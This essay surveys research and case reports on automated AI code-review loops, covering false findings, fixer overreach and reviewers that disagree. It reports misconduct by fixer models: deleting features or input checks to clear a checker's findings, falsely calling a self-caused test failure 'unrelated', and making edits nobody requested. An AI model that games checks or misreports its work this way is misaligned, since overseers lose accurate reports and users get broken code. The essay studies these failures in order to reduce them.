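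The request to rethink makes this more than a spending limit. If every round finds another bug in how a program handles refunds, the design may be at fault, and a simpler one could remove all bugs of that kind at once. But a new design also means new code, with faults that no reviewer has looked for yet. If a pull request's faults are unrelated, a rethink helps little, and the pull request just needs more review.

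It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the cap. The average number of rounds can be broken down as

```
average = 1 + (share reaching round 2) + (share reaching round 3) + ...
```

if every pull request gets at least one review. An average of 1.32 therefore means that at most 32 percent of pull requests went to a second round. A cap at three has no direct effect on that share, because it applies only to pull requests that have already had three rounds.

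The share of pull requests that reached a second round before the change is missing. If every review had the same chance of leading to another, an average of 2.08 rounds would imply a chance of 52 percent, and about 7 percent of pull requests would reach a fifth round, not far from the reported 1 in 11. Capping every run at three rounds would then lower the average only to 1.79. It fell to 1.32, so on that assumption something besides the cap also lowered it. A few extremely long runs could change this estimate, because they raise the average a lot and the cap removes nearly all of their rounds.

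Several other changes may have shortened the loops. Wang reports that most of the team's review now happens before a pull request exists, so faults the agents fix at that stage add no rounds to the count. The reviewer was changing too. As paddo notes from the post, the team turns past incidents into test cases for the reviewer and keeps a change to its prompts, tools or model only if the score goes up. A reviewer that finds more on its first pass would shorten loops even without a cap. Authors may also have started opening smaller pull requests, or told their agents to ignore nits, once they knew there was a limit.

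The figures also don't show whether the cap let more faults through, since fewer rounds could mean better code or just less searching. From June to September, the share of merged pull requests that the team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent, while the number merged more than doubled. This is reassuring, because many more missed bugs should have pushed reverts up. But other changes the team made over those months could also have affected the revert rate, which excludes bugs that nobody has noticed and those that engineers fixed with a further change. A direct test would be to keep reviewing a random sample of capped pull requests after the third round, without letting the fixer change them, and count the serious faults found.

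## Faults reported in code that has none

Many people who watch these loops suspect that the reviewer invents problems. A developer's blog post, *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* (2026), says more mildly that a reviewer with no limit will keep producing findings "because finding things is its job", and that past some depth the findings concern the review process more than the product. If so, a loop can run for many rounds on code that needed no revision.

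### Four kinds of unwelcome finding

Suppose an agent writes a working function that logs users out after 30 minutes without activity. The reviewer might claim that it logs them out after 29 minutes, a false finding that running the code would expose. It might say that the variable `t` needs a clearer name, which is a true but trivial point, or nit. It might object that users get no warning before the logout, although nobody asked for one. This is an *added requirement*. Or it might ask for a test of what happens when the clocks change. That request reports no fault, but a careful colleague could reasonably make it.

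To reduce such findings, a team has to know which kind it is getting. Tests can refute a false finding but not a nit, because a nit is true. A written specification can settle whether the warning was required, unless the author forgot to include it. Whether the extra test is worth having depends on the project.

### Bug-fixing on programs that already worked

The most direct measurement comes from Wang-Lin and colleagues, whose model kept switching between `l - k` and `l - k + 1`. They picked 20 programming-contest problems at random and 40 C++ programs that contestants had submitted for each. Some of these 800 programs were correct, meaning they passed all the hidden tests for their problem, 23 on average, within a time limit. The median program was about 40 lines long. Two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did the bug-fixing.

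The models worked in one of two formats. In the whole-file format, the model wrote out the entire corrected program. In the single-edit format, it first described in a few sentences what the program did and whether it looked correct. It then named the most important bug, if any, and gave a passage to find and its replacement. The instructions said that the program might or might not contain bugs, and that the model should write "None" to leave the code unchanged if it found none. The model did not have the problem statement, so it had to guess from the code what the program was for. It also had no memory of earlier rounds.

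The repair and damage rates are per round, calculated over all the rounds of a run. In runs that began with a correct program, the repair rate therefore measures how often the model fixed something it had broken earlier. The table gives the results without randomness, and its last column gives the long-run share of correct programs, calculated as r/(r+d).

| Model and format | Starting programs | Repair rate | Damage rate | r/(r+d) |
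|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, single edits | correct | 4.1% | 42.4% | 9% |
| Qwen, single edits | incorrect | 0.4% | 44.0% | 1% |
| Qwen, whole file | correct | 1.6% | 9.9% | 14% |
| Qwen, whole file | incorrect | 1.9% | 6.3% | 23% |
| Gemini, single edits | correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17% |
| Gemini, single edits | incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Gemini, whole file | correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
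| Gemini, whole file | incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |

The damage rate is higher than the repair rate in every row but the last. With randomness switched on, both rates were lower, but the damage rate was still higher in every configuration. For example, when Qwen made single edits, it broke 19 percent of correct programs per round and repaired 0.5 percent of the ones it had broken.

These figures also give a minimum for how often the models reported bugs in correct code. In the single-edit format, a model had to report a bug before changing anything. Qwen broke 42.4 percent of the correct programs it looked at, so it must have reported a false bug in at least that many. The real share is probably higher, since some false findings lead to harmless edits. A few of these findings could be real faults that 23 tests missed, but that can't explain edits that made a program fail tests it had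 passed.

The 9 percent in the first row means that only about one program in eleven would be correct in the long run if both rates stayed the same in every round and for every program, and the loop never stopped. With constant rates, the starting programs would make no difference in the long run, yet for the same model and format the table gives 9 percent from correct programs and 1 percent from incorrect ones. Perhaps Qwen can undo its own bad edit more easily than it can find a contestant's mistake. The loop can also stop, because a correct program that the model leaves unchanged stays correct for good. The 9 percent shows how lopsided the two rates are, but I would not use it as a forecast.

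Single edits did far more damage than whole-file rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model has often learned only one of the many correct ways to write a given program. It can substitute that version when it rewrites the whole file, but when it makes one edit at a time, it treats differences from that version as bugs and produces a mixture of two designs. They did not test this hypothesis.

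### Stronger models that know the task

Both models in that study are small, and neither knew what the programs were for. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, used much stronger models and gave the reviewer the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 medium and hard contest problems, and each then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer made one pass, could not run the code, and returned a final program. Their counts of fixes and regressions give these rates:

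| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 (64%) | 6 of 83 (7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 106 (3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |

Even at damage rates of 3 to 12 percent, far below Qwen's 42 percent, a model can break more programs than it repairs. GPT-5.5 broke ten more of Claude's drafts than it repaired, mostly because the drafts had so few faults to repair. In one case, it replaced a working sorted list with a different data structure, and the new version failed.

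GPT-5.5 broke a larger share of Claude's correct drafts than of its own. This is consistent with the idea that models mistake unfamiliar code for wrong code. However, the numbers are small, and Claude's correct drafts include solutions to problems that GPT-5.5 had failed to solve, which are presumably harder to review.

Xiang and colleagues point to a weakness in their own prompt. The reviewer could return the original draft, but it always had to write out a program and was never asked to decide first whether any change was needed. They suggest adding that decision as a separate step.

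### A signal inside the model

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked for what inside Qwen triggers an edit. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. In a separate prompt, the researchers asked Qwen whether each program contained a bug, allowing only Y or N as an answer. They collected two groups of programs, those for which Qwen gave Y a probability above 90 percent and those for which it gave N a probability that high. Then they averaged the activations over each group and subtracted the N average from the Y average. The difference is a direction, and the further a program's activations lie along it, the more the program resembles those that Qwen labels buggy.

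In the early and middle layers, this score separated the two groups moderately well, with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8 (guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1). By layer 19, the AUC was close to 1. The direction used for the score there was almost unrelated to the one that makes the model choose Y over N, which suggests that a high score doesn't simply mean the model is about to write the letter Y.

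The researchers also changed the activations while the model worked. When they subtracted half of the direction at layer 22, the bug-fixing loop stopped. Every correct program stayed correct, but the model repaired none of the incorrect ones. Adding half of the direction made the loop run slightly longer, until the model began trying to edit lines that weren't in the file. When they added somewhat more, Qwen wrote that a working Hello World program "is correct and contains a bug". When they subtracted that same larger amount, it reported no spelling error in a program that printed "Hello, Word!"

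This is good evidence that the signal affects how readily Qwen edits, but weaker evidence about why false findings happen. The two groups were based on Qwen's opinions rather than the test results, so the signal was bound to appear when Qwen was confident about a false bug. The cause of the mistaken opinion is still unknown. The experiment also covers only one small model, and turning the signal down suppressed true findings along with false ones.

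### Requirements that nobody wrote

A reviewer that knows the task can still report faults in correct code, even when the question is very simple. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of a Python function and some code, and asked whether the code met the requirement. They used more than 700 tasks, each with correct and buggy versions of the code. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a verdict, an explanation if the verdict was no, and a corrected program. The table shows how often three of the models rejected correct code on two sets of tasks.

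| Model | Tasks | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | HumanEval | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | HumanEval | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | MBPP | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |

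On HumanEval, the longest prompt cut the number of buggy programs that GPT-4o accepted from four to none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 43 to 120. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation or the fix, so writing the explanation can't have affected the verdict. Apparently, asking for an explanation and a fix was enough to make rejection more likely.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these mistaken rejections. Of these, 48 percent claimed a logic error, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14 percent involved added requirements, 13 percent imaginary mistakes at boundary values, and 12 percent misreadings of the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, but the prompt asked only about the requirement, so few were likely.

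Some of the rejections may be defensible, because the descriptions can be ambiguous and a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings. A reviewer that asks for behaviour missing from the description is sometimes pointing out a real omission. The models are also older than those teams use now, so the direction of the effect matters more than the percentages.

The explanations were unreliable even when the verdict was right. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation described the symptom correctly 98 percent of the time but identified the type of fault only 59 percent. In a loop, an explanation that gets the type of fault wrong can send the fixer to the wrong line, even though the code does fail.

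Jin and Chen reduced the false rejections by running both the original program and the model's proposed fix. If the original passed the tests and the fix changed nothing or broke something, they overturned the rejection. On HumanEval this cut the average rate of false rejection from about 55 to 16 percent, but it also let through slightly more programs with bugs. The method used the benchmark's own reference tests, and few real projects have comparable tests.

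### CriticGPT and the cost of a longer list

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they preferred. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task, but it also produced far more nitpicks and hallucinated bugs.

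McAleese and colleagues found that a critique was more likely to include the inserted bug if it made more claims. Models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones. To control this, they generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, repeatedly forcing the model to quote another passage and comment on it. They chose the critique with the highest value of

```
predicted human rating + bonus × number of quoted passages
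```

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more spurious ones. "LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" leaves open which setting is best for training. Critiques that a person had edited contained fewer spurious claims than CriticGPT's own critiques did at any bonus setting with the same coverage of real bugs.

Their measurements combine hallucinated bugs and nitpicks in a single rating, so they don't show how much of the noise was false and how much was trivial. In another experiment, they ran the critic on ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24 percent of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6 percent of such answers as severely. Most of the critic's complaints were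 therefore not serious, but it did find real faults in work that people had passed.

### Training and prompting for precision

By the end of 2025 OpenAI had decided which side of the trade-off it wanted for a product. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, the company's researchers explain that they gave up some recall, the share of real bugs the reviewer catches, for better precision, the share of its findings that are right. They expected developers to stop using a noisy reviewer. If P is the chance that a finding is correct, S what a correct finding saves, V the cost of checking it and F the harm from a false alarm, they want findings for which

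```
P·S − V − (1−P)·F
```

is as large as possible. Rearranging gives the break-even point: a finding is worth reporting only if P is greater than (V+F)/(S+F). Take V = 1 and F = 2 as invented costs. A serious bug with S = 10 is worth reporting if it is more than 25 percent likely to be real. For a nit with S = 1, even a certain finding only breaks even. In an unattended loop, V is mainly the cost of running the fixer, while F includes any working code it breaks and the extra round that follows.

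The training seems to have worked. Given only the diff, GPT-5 found many important bugs but raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical bugs with fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further. Trębacz and colleagues report that the trained reviewer commented on only 36 percent of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent had written on its own.

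Authors changed their code in response to 46 percent of those comments. The other 54 percent are not all false findings, since an author can decline a nit or put off fixing a real problem. This rate also stops being useful in a loop where the fixer obeys every comment, because it would be close to 100 percent whether or not the comments were correct.

When OpenAI trains code-writing models, it wants its automatic checkers to catch as many mistakes as possible, and it accepts checkers that are too sensitive. Trębacz and colleagues warn against using the same checker for both training and code review. A team that used a training checker in its review loop could expect many false findings.

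Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* recommends telling the reviewer to report every issue, including doubtful and minor ones, with a confidence level and a severity for each, so that a later step can filter the list. It recommends this because Opus 4.8 may take an instruction such as "be conservative" so literally that it finds a bug and doesn't report it. If the reviewer has to do its own filtering, the guide suggests a concrete threshold, such as bugs that could cause incorrect behaviour or a failed test, instead of a vague word like "important". Anthropic also offers teams a sample rule that limits nits to five per review.

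When Anthropic launched its hosted reviewer, it said that its own engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. Engineers may not bother to mark false findings they ignore, so the true share could be higher. The figure also isn't comparable with Jin and Chen's, which measures how often a model rejects correct code. Anthropic's is a share of all findings, most of which came from code with real bugs.

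The length of a loop depends on how often the reviewer reports something when the code is already clean. Anthropic's figures allow a rough upper limit for small changes. Only 31 percent of pull requests under 50 lines received any finding, true or false. If clean pull requests are no more likely than the rest to receive a finding, and the reviews are independent, it takes at most about 1.5 reviews on average to get a review with no findings.

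### Why reviewers do it

Of the possible causes, the wording of the request has the strongest evidence. GPT-4o rejected far more correct code when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound", and advises limiting it to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. There is less evidence that reviewers invent problems because they have no way to report none. Qwen could write "None", the models that Jin and Chen tested could answer yes, and GPT-5.5 could return Claude's draft unchanged, but all of them still found fault with correct code. An explicit option to report no problems may help, and Anthropic's hosted reviewer has one, but none of these experiments compared the same prompt with and without it.

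Missing information probably causes some false alarms too. A reviewer without information about a program's purpose has to guess it, and OpenAI's reviewer raised fewer false alarms when it could read the rest of the repository and run the code.

It is less clear whether training rewards models for reporting faults. CriticGPT was trained mostly on code that contained a bug, so it had few chances to learn when to report nothing. It still hallucinated fewer bugs than ChatGPT, and it was even more cautious before the researchers added the search for longer critiques. OpenAI's later reviewer also became more precise with training. In both cases, training a model specifically to review reduced the problem. The way companies train chat models could still create a general habit of reporting something, but these studies did not test that.

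The evidence for a bias towards editing is GPT-5.5's rewrites of working drafts and the signal in Qwen. Neither clearly distinguishes such a bias from a mistaken judgment of the code.

None of these studies or documents shows a reviewer inventing problems to prolong the activity. That motive is also unnecessary to explain the experimental results. Wang-Lin and colleagues showed their models only the current program, with no history and no mention of another round. Jin and Chen asked a single question, and Xiang and colleagues allowed a single review. The models still reported or "repaired" faults in correct code, with no sign that the review would continue.

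An agent that can see the whole exchange might behave differently. Researchers could test this by telling some reviewers that no further round will follow and comparing their findings with those of reviewers that expect one. Until someone does, it is more useful to check how a reviewer responds to evidence. *The migration that was finished until a stranger looked* recommends recording every finding that the evidence disproves as withdrawn, and describes a reviewer that never retracts a wrong finding as "just arguing".

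## How a fix creates the next round's work

A correct finding can still lead to worse code, depending on how the fixer responds. The fixer may change more than the finding requires (*overreach*). Or several reviewers may want different repairs for the same fault, so no single edit satisfies them all. In both cases, reviewers have something new to report in the next round.

### A request for tests

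Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) gives a simple example of overreach. Claude Opus had to fix a bug in the web browser qutebrowser, which scaled some percentages wrongly when reading colours. Opus's patch passed every test. Imbue's open-source review tool, *Vet*, then correctly reported that the patch included no regression tests, and recommended adding some for percentages and boundary values. Adding them should have carried little risk.

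The fixer was Claude Sonnet, a weaker model. It added the tests, but it also changed how colour values were rounded, which nobody had asked for. When it ran the project's tests, one failed, on the colour `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)`. Sonnet said the failure was "unrelated to our changes" and finished, although its new rounding had caused the failure.

An existing test had caught the regression, but Sonnet misread the result. Another review might have found the bad rounding, but the loop would then have spent a round on a fault that did not exist before the earlier review.

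### How often review damaged working code

The colour bug comes from a larger experiment. Imbue selected 175 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real changes to open-source software. It ran a writer, a reviewer and a fixer on tasks from qutebrowser and Ansible, a tool for managing servers. Each agent worked in its own sandbox and did not see the others' conversations. The fixer received the patch and the review, but not the benchmark's hidden tests. Imbue tested every patch four times and kept the lowest score, so a test that passed only sometimes counted as a failure.

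The mean score did not change significantly, and in more than 70 percent of trials the score did not change at all, though the fixers edited the code in many of those trials. In one, Vet found that qutebrowser repeated some start-up work every time another part of the program requested its version. The fixer corrected this, but no benchmark test measured the improvement. The score did rise for a patch to Ansible's firewall module, which had passed 22 of 23 tests. Anthropic's hosted reviewer reported two issues, and all four combinations of fixer and review format then passed all 23.

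To measure only the damage that fixes cause, Imbue took 15 tasks that the writer had already solved completely. Vet flagged eight of them, six for needing more tests and two for logic errors or possible edge cases. After the fixers had finished, one of the 15 solutions no longer passed.

One in 15 is about 7 percent, close to the damage rates of 3 to 12 percent that Xiang and colleagues measured with other models. But a sample this small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 32 percent. The experiment also covers only one review and revision, so it does not show whether a second round would have repaired the regression or added to it.

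Imbue concludes that the reviewers' findings were legitimate and that the fixer caused the trouble. Imbue makes a reviewer, so this conclusion serves its interests, but the most severe example it gives involves Anthropic's reviewer, not its own.

### More explanation, larger edits

In that example, Opus had reorganised how Ansible works with SELinux, a security system for Linux, by adding a compatibility layer that ten files used. The patch passed 16 of 17 tests. Anthropic's reviewer then reported a memory leak, a doubled full stop and some dead code. Imbue gave these findings to Sonnet in two forms: the full review, which ran to more than 6,000 characters and included the reviewer's reasoning, and a summary of less than 1,000 characters.

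Given the summary, Sonnet dealt with all three findings in four lines of source code, and the number of passing tests stayed at 16. Given the full review, it restructured the SELinux code across eight files, changing 113 lines, and the number of passing tests fell to 8. All nine tests that checked the task itself had passed before and now failed, so the eight passes must be the eight older tests, one of which had failed before.

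According to Imbue, the long analysis gave Sonnet enough material to invent its own approach and get it wrong. One pair of runs can't establish that, since Sonnet might have produced a different edit given the same text again. The company therefore also counted the lines fixers changed in 64 trials on 16 tasks. The last column below assumes that each row covers 16 trials.

| Fixer and review format | Average lines changed | Largest edit | Average without the largest edit |
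|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, full review | 11 | 58 | about 8 |
| Opus, summary | 9 | 52 | about 6 |
| Sonnet, full review | 46 | 343 | about 26 |
| Sonnet, summary | 19 | 160 | about 10 |

Sonnet changed more than twice as much after a full review as after a summary, even excluding a single 343-line edit that made up nearly half of its changes after full reviews. The review format made little difference to how much Opus changed. Large edits make it harder to keep R, the average number of new findings per fix, below 1, because every new line gives the next review more to examine. They aren't harmful in themselves, especially if they consist of tests that the reviewer requested.

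In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5, the weaker writer, broke more of Claude's solutions than it repaired. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* compares this to a junior developer rewriting a senior's work, and concludes roughly that the fixer should be at least as strong as the writer. However, neither this experiment nor Imbue's separates the fixer's strength from its familiarity with the style of the code. In Imbue's two detailed examples, Opus had written the code, so an Opus fixer was editing code in its own style, which it may have been less inclined to rewrite.

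### Permission to leave a finding alone

The easiest remedy Imbue found was to change one sentence in the fixer's prompt. Imbue had originally told the fixer to fix the issues identified in the review comments. In one softer version, it told the fixer to address them "when you are confident the fix is correct". In another, it told the fixer to decide whether it could repair each issue without breaking existing behaviour, and to skip the issue if it wasn't confident. According to Imbue, every softer version reduced Sonnet's overreach and removed its catastrophic regressions, and the exact wording mattered little. Opus's behaviour changed little under the softer prompts.

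Agents seldom decline to change code unless they have permission to decline. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked coding agents to refactor code that was already clean, and the agents left it unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

But a fixer that is allowed to skip findings can skip true ones. In the SELinux example, the memory leak was the hard finding and also the one most worth repairing. Imbue recommends that people concentrate on whatever the fixer skips, which works if people are there. In an unattended loop, the reviewer may report the leak again in the next round, which lengthens the loop without making the code safer. The fixer needs a way to record why it skipped a finding, and the reviewer needs to see that record.

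A product can also filter findings before the fixer starts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says in *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support* that its automatic fixer runs only when findings are "substantial enough to warrant a fix". That test depends on how much the finding matters, whereas under Imbue's wording the choice depends on how sure the fixer is of the repair. A serious bug with a difficult repair would pass Cursor's test but might fail Imbue's.

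Larger studies support the idea that wording can restrain a fixer, at least on small programs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 correct Python functions, which averaged about ten lines, so they knew the smallest possible repair. Models often rewrote far more than they needed to. In one case the correct repair changed a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding checks and conversions that no test required.

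Zhu and colleagues then added a clause asking the model to keep as much of the original code as possible. They measured excess editing as the share of the function's code that the model changed, minus the share that the smallest repair would have changed. Average excess editing fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it dropped in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of functions repaired on the first try rose by 2.3 percentage points. Unlike Imbue's clause, this one limits how much the model changes without allowing it to skip the repair.

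The evidence from whole projects is less encouraging. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared successful patches from 28 automated repair systems with the developers' own patches for the same issues. The median system changed 122 percent more lines than the developers did, and prompts asking for a minimal patch barely helped. Luo and colleagues link the extra size to deeper design choices, such as repeated refinement and giving the model a lot of context. This fits Imbue's result with long reviews, although Luo and colleagues also offer their own trained model as the remedy.

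### What the extra lines contain

A patch can be large without overreaching. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark Luo and colleagues also used, 61 percent of the extra edits were tests and 13 percent were documentation. On average, 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14 percent in the developers' patches.

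By this measure, most agents were no worse than people. Tests miss some behaviour that developers want, so not every "unneeded" block is useless. Goel and colleagues ran additional checks on these blocks and found that 89 percent changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on inputs the tests never tried. A reviewer therefore can't safely skip such code, and each block could lead to findings.

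The study also traced each block to the step that produced it. Across all blocks, 25 percent of those from an agent's first fix were unneeded, compared with 29 percent of those from later revisions. If revising were the main cause of overreach, the gap should be wider. But these agents were revising their own work in a single session, while Imbue's fixers received someone else's patch and a list of complaints. Goel and colleagues also looked only at runs that ended with passing tests, so their sample would not have included a fixer that broke the program by rewriting its rounding.

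### Clearing the finding without repairing the code

A fixer can also remove a problem by deleting the feature that contains it. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted faults in 25 pull requests, each of which added a small feature to an open-source project. Most of the faults broke a project rule, such as a ban on one part of the program using another. CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's company sells, reported the faults, and three Claude models tried to repair them, five times per pull request.

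The models sometimes cleared a finding by deleting a file that the pull request had added, or by emptying it of code, which removed the feature along with the fault. When the checker did not look for deletions, this happened in 19 of 125 runs with Haiku 4.5, 29 with Sonnet 5.5 and 17 with Fable 5.1. The numbers fell to 7, 2 and 0 when the checker reported the deletion as a new finding.

Because of the extra finding, Sonnet needed a second session in 46 runs instead of 19, and Fable in 18 instead of 7. A team that judged its loop only by length would have preferred the version that deleted features. Even the stricter version missed some deletions. In two Python pull requests, the fixer sometimes kept the file but satisfied the rule about which parts of the program could use which others by deleting the check on user input that the pull request was supposed to add.

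An agent can also make the opposite mistake and repair too little. One of Wynter's pull requests added a required parameter to a shared function but left four calls without it. The checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped. The checker then reported nothing more, so those runs ended with three calls still broken. Without the checker, Haiku had repaired the fault all five times. If later reviews had caught the remaining calls, this one fault could have taken up to four rounds to fix.

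Sonnet and Fable gave the new parameter a default value, which made all four calls valid with one edit to the function. This was a better repair, but an instruction to edit only the lines the checker reported would have ruled it out. A more useful rule is that the fixer may edit wherever the fault requires but should not change behaviour that already works.

Wynter also gave fixers comments that GitHub Copilot's reviewer had made on five pull requests with no planted fault. Haiku and Sonnet each edited code in 12 of 15 runs. Many of the comments concerned code quality, so some of the edits may have been improvements. But needless edits can break working code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), 17.5 percent of the edits that reviewers proposed for correct programs failed their tests or did not run.

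Overreach can also begin with the reviewer. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a task in Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, where an agent had to add one option to a function that writes tables. Working alone, the agent did this in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. In a version with a reviewer and a critic, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic did not object that this was outside the task, so the reviewer's guess about future use became a requirement. To meet it, the agent added a `read()` method and removed a setting that other code relied on, and the new patch failed.

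### Three instructions for one repair

Reviewers can agree on a fault without giving the fixer a clear instruction. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, a July 2026 post by company engineer Shane Schisler, describes such a run. The writer had to build a safer way for users to change their email address. To change it, a user would have to confirm their password, receive a token at the old address and present it within 24 hours.

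The writer built this correctly, but the website's existing general function for updating a user's record, `PUT /api/user`, still saved a new email address immediately. Anyone who could use that function could bypass the new confirmation. The security reviewer reported the bypass as a blocking finding in the first round.

The reviewers agreed that the bypass was real, but they described the repair differently. One wanted the function to "reject" email changes, another wanted it to "strip" the email address from the request, and a third wanted it to "ignore" the address. Suppose a settings page loads a user's whole record, the user corrects the spelling of her name, and the page sends the whole record back with her email address in it. The three instructions then have these effects:

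| Instruction | Response | New name | Email address in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | error | not saved | causes the error |
| Strip | success | saved | removed before the update |
| Ignore | success | saved | stays in the request, but the update skips it |

No edit can follow all three, because the same request can't both fail and succeed. Stripping and ignoring differ much less, since both leave the same saved record and only code that reads the request before the update could detect the difference. A person would probably treat those two as one suggestion, but the fixer received all three as separate items in a flat list. A reviewer that looks for its own wording in the code may also report the point again.

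In the first revision, the fixer chose to reject any request that included an email address. These requests now got HTTP error 422, which means the server understood the request but wouldn't process its contents. This closed the bypass but broke every part of the software that sent back the full user record. The next revision repaired those parts. Then four reviewers, covering security, access control, architecture and code quality, reported the bypass again.

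The loop reached its limit of three rounds after about half an hour. It ended with 37 findings, seven of them blocking, and the bypass was still open.

The direct cause of the failure seems to be that the fixer handled one complaint at a time. It closed the bypass but broke the callers, then repaired the callers and apparently let email changes through again. Stripping the address would have closed the bypass and kept the callers working. Schisler attributes the failure partly to the three wordings, though they can't be the whole explanation because any of the three repairs would have closed the bypass. Schisler also points out that the repair had to keep two functions consistent, which is difficult for an agent that revises one file at a time.

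Blocking findings rose from one after the first review to seven after the second, which makes the code look worse than it was. Four reviewers reported the same bypass, so the seven probably include several copies of one fault. Merging the copies would have made the count more accurate and helped the fixer. A finding that stated the required behaviour and left the choice of edit to the fixer would also have helped. It could have said that a request that includes an email address must still succeed, but must not change the saved address. That rules out rejecting the request and allows either of the other repairs.

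This is one run, and Contrast Security did not repeat it with reviewers that agreed on the wording. The company sells application security software, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary review loops miss security faults. But Schisler also writes that "most runs in our broader matrix converge cleanly", without giving a number. Contrast Security's *AI Code Security* reports that for common flaws, such as a server that fetches any web address a user submits, one round of review usually leads to a thorough repair and a second handles the edge cases. The email bypass is a harder kind of fault because each function looks reasonable until someone considers them together.

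Schisler advises teams to hand a run to a person when the number of blocking findings doesn't fall between rounds. This run would have met that condition after the second review.

### Demands that are truly opposed

The three wordings had a workable compromise. Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* describes a different run, in which two reviewers wanted opposite things. The writer had to build a function that let administrators delete database records. The first version had no authentication, so anyone who could reach the function could use it. The review panel objected, and the fixer added a login check, an administrator role and other protections. Five of the six reviewers were then satisfied.

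The sixth reviewer had instructions to flag anything that went beyond the specification. The specification didn't mention authentication, so it reported the new authentication as high-severity scope creep. This objection had the same severity as the security findings, and the fixer had no rule for choosing between them. In the last revision, the fixer removed the authentication, which left the function open to anyone on the network again.

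The product reviewer was right that the specification, read literally, did not require authentication. Teams often try to suppress findings that add requirements because they make loops longer, but this one was the most important finding of the run. A rule limiting reviewers to the specification would have prevented the conflict by leaving the function unprotected from the start.

*Too Many Cooks* argues that security tends to lose such conflicts. Security findings usually ask for more code and product findings for less, and deleting the disputed code is the easiest way to satisfy a list of complaints. Wynter's deletions show that fixers do this when they can. But the fixers in Imbue's experiment caused trouble mostly by adding and rewriting code, so it seems unlikely that fixers generally prefer deletion. What a fixer removes probably depends on which complaint mentions the code most directly.

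The company proposes barring product and feature reviewers from making a fixer remove a security control. This rule would have saved the authentication, but it would also protect a security measure added because of a false finding, and later rounds would then have to build around it. A person could settle the matter by correcting the specification with one sentence stating who may delete records.

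### Two users' loops

In a forum post titled *Agent is battling until eternity with the 'code reviewer'*, a user of Replit, a service that builds apps from written requests, describes a loop that "goes on forever unless I stop it", in which the agent kept adding unnecessary features to a simple app. Overreach by the fixer, added requirements from the reviewer, or both could explain this. Another user replied that with an earlier version he used to ask for only the critical recommendations and explicitly reject the rest, so he was deciding which changes were worth making, which neither agent did.

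Josh Sherman, a programmer who built his own agents, describes the cause in more detail in *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* (2026). He found that the reviewer kept requesting changes on unusually large pull requests. As the worker, his name for the fixer, made those changes, the pull request's written description matched the code less and less. The reviewer relied on that description, so each revision could create a new mismatch for it to flag. The exchange continued until the system called Sherman.

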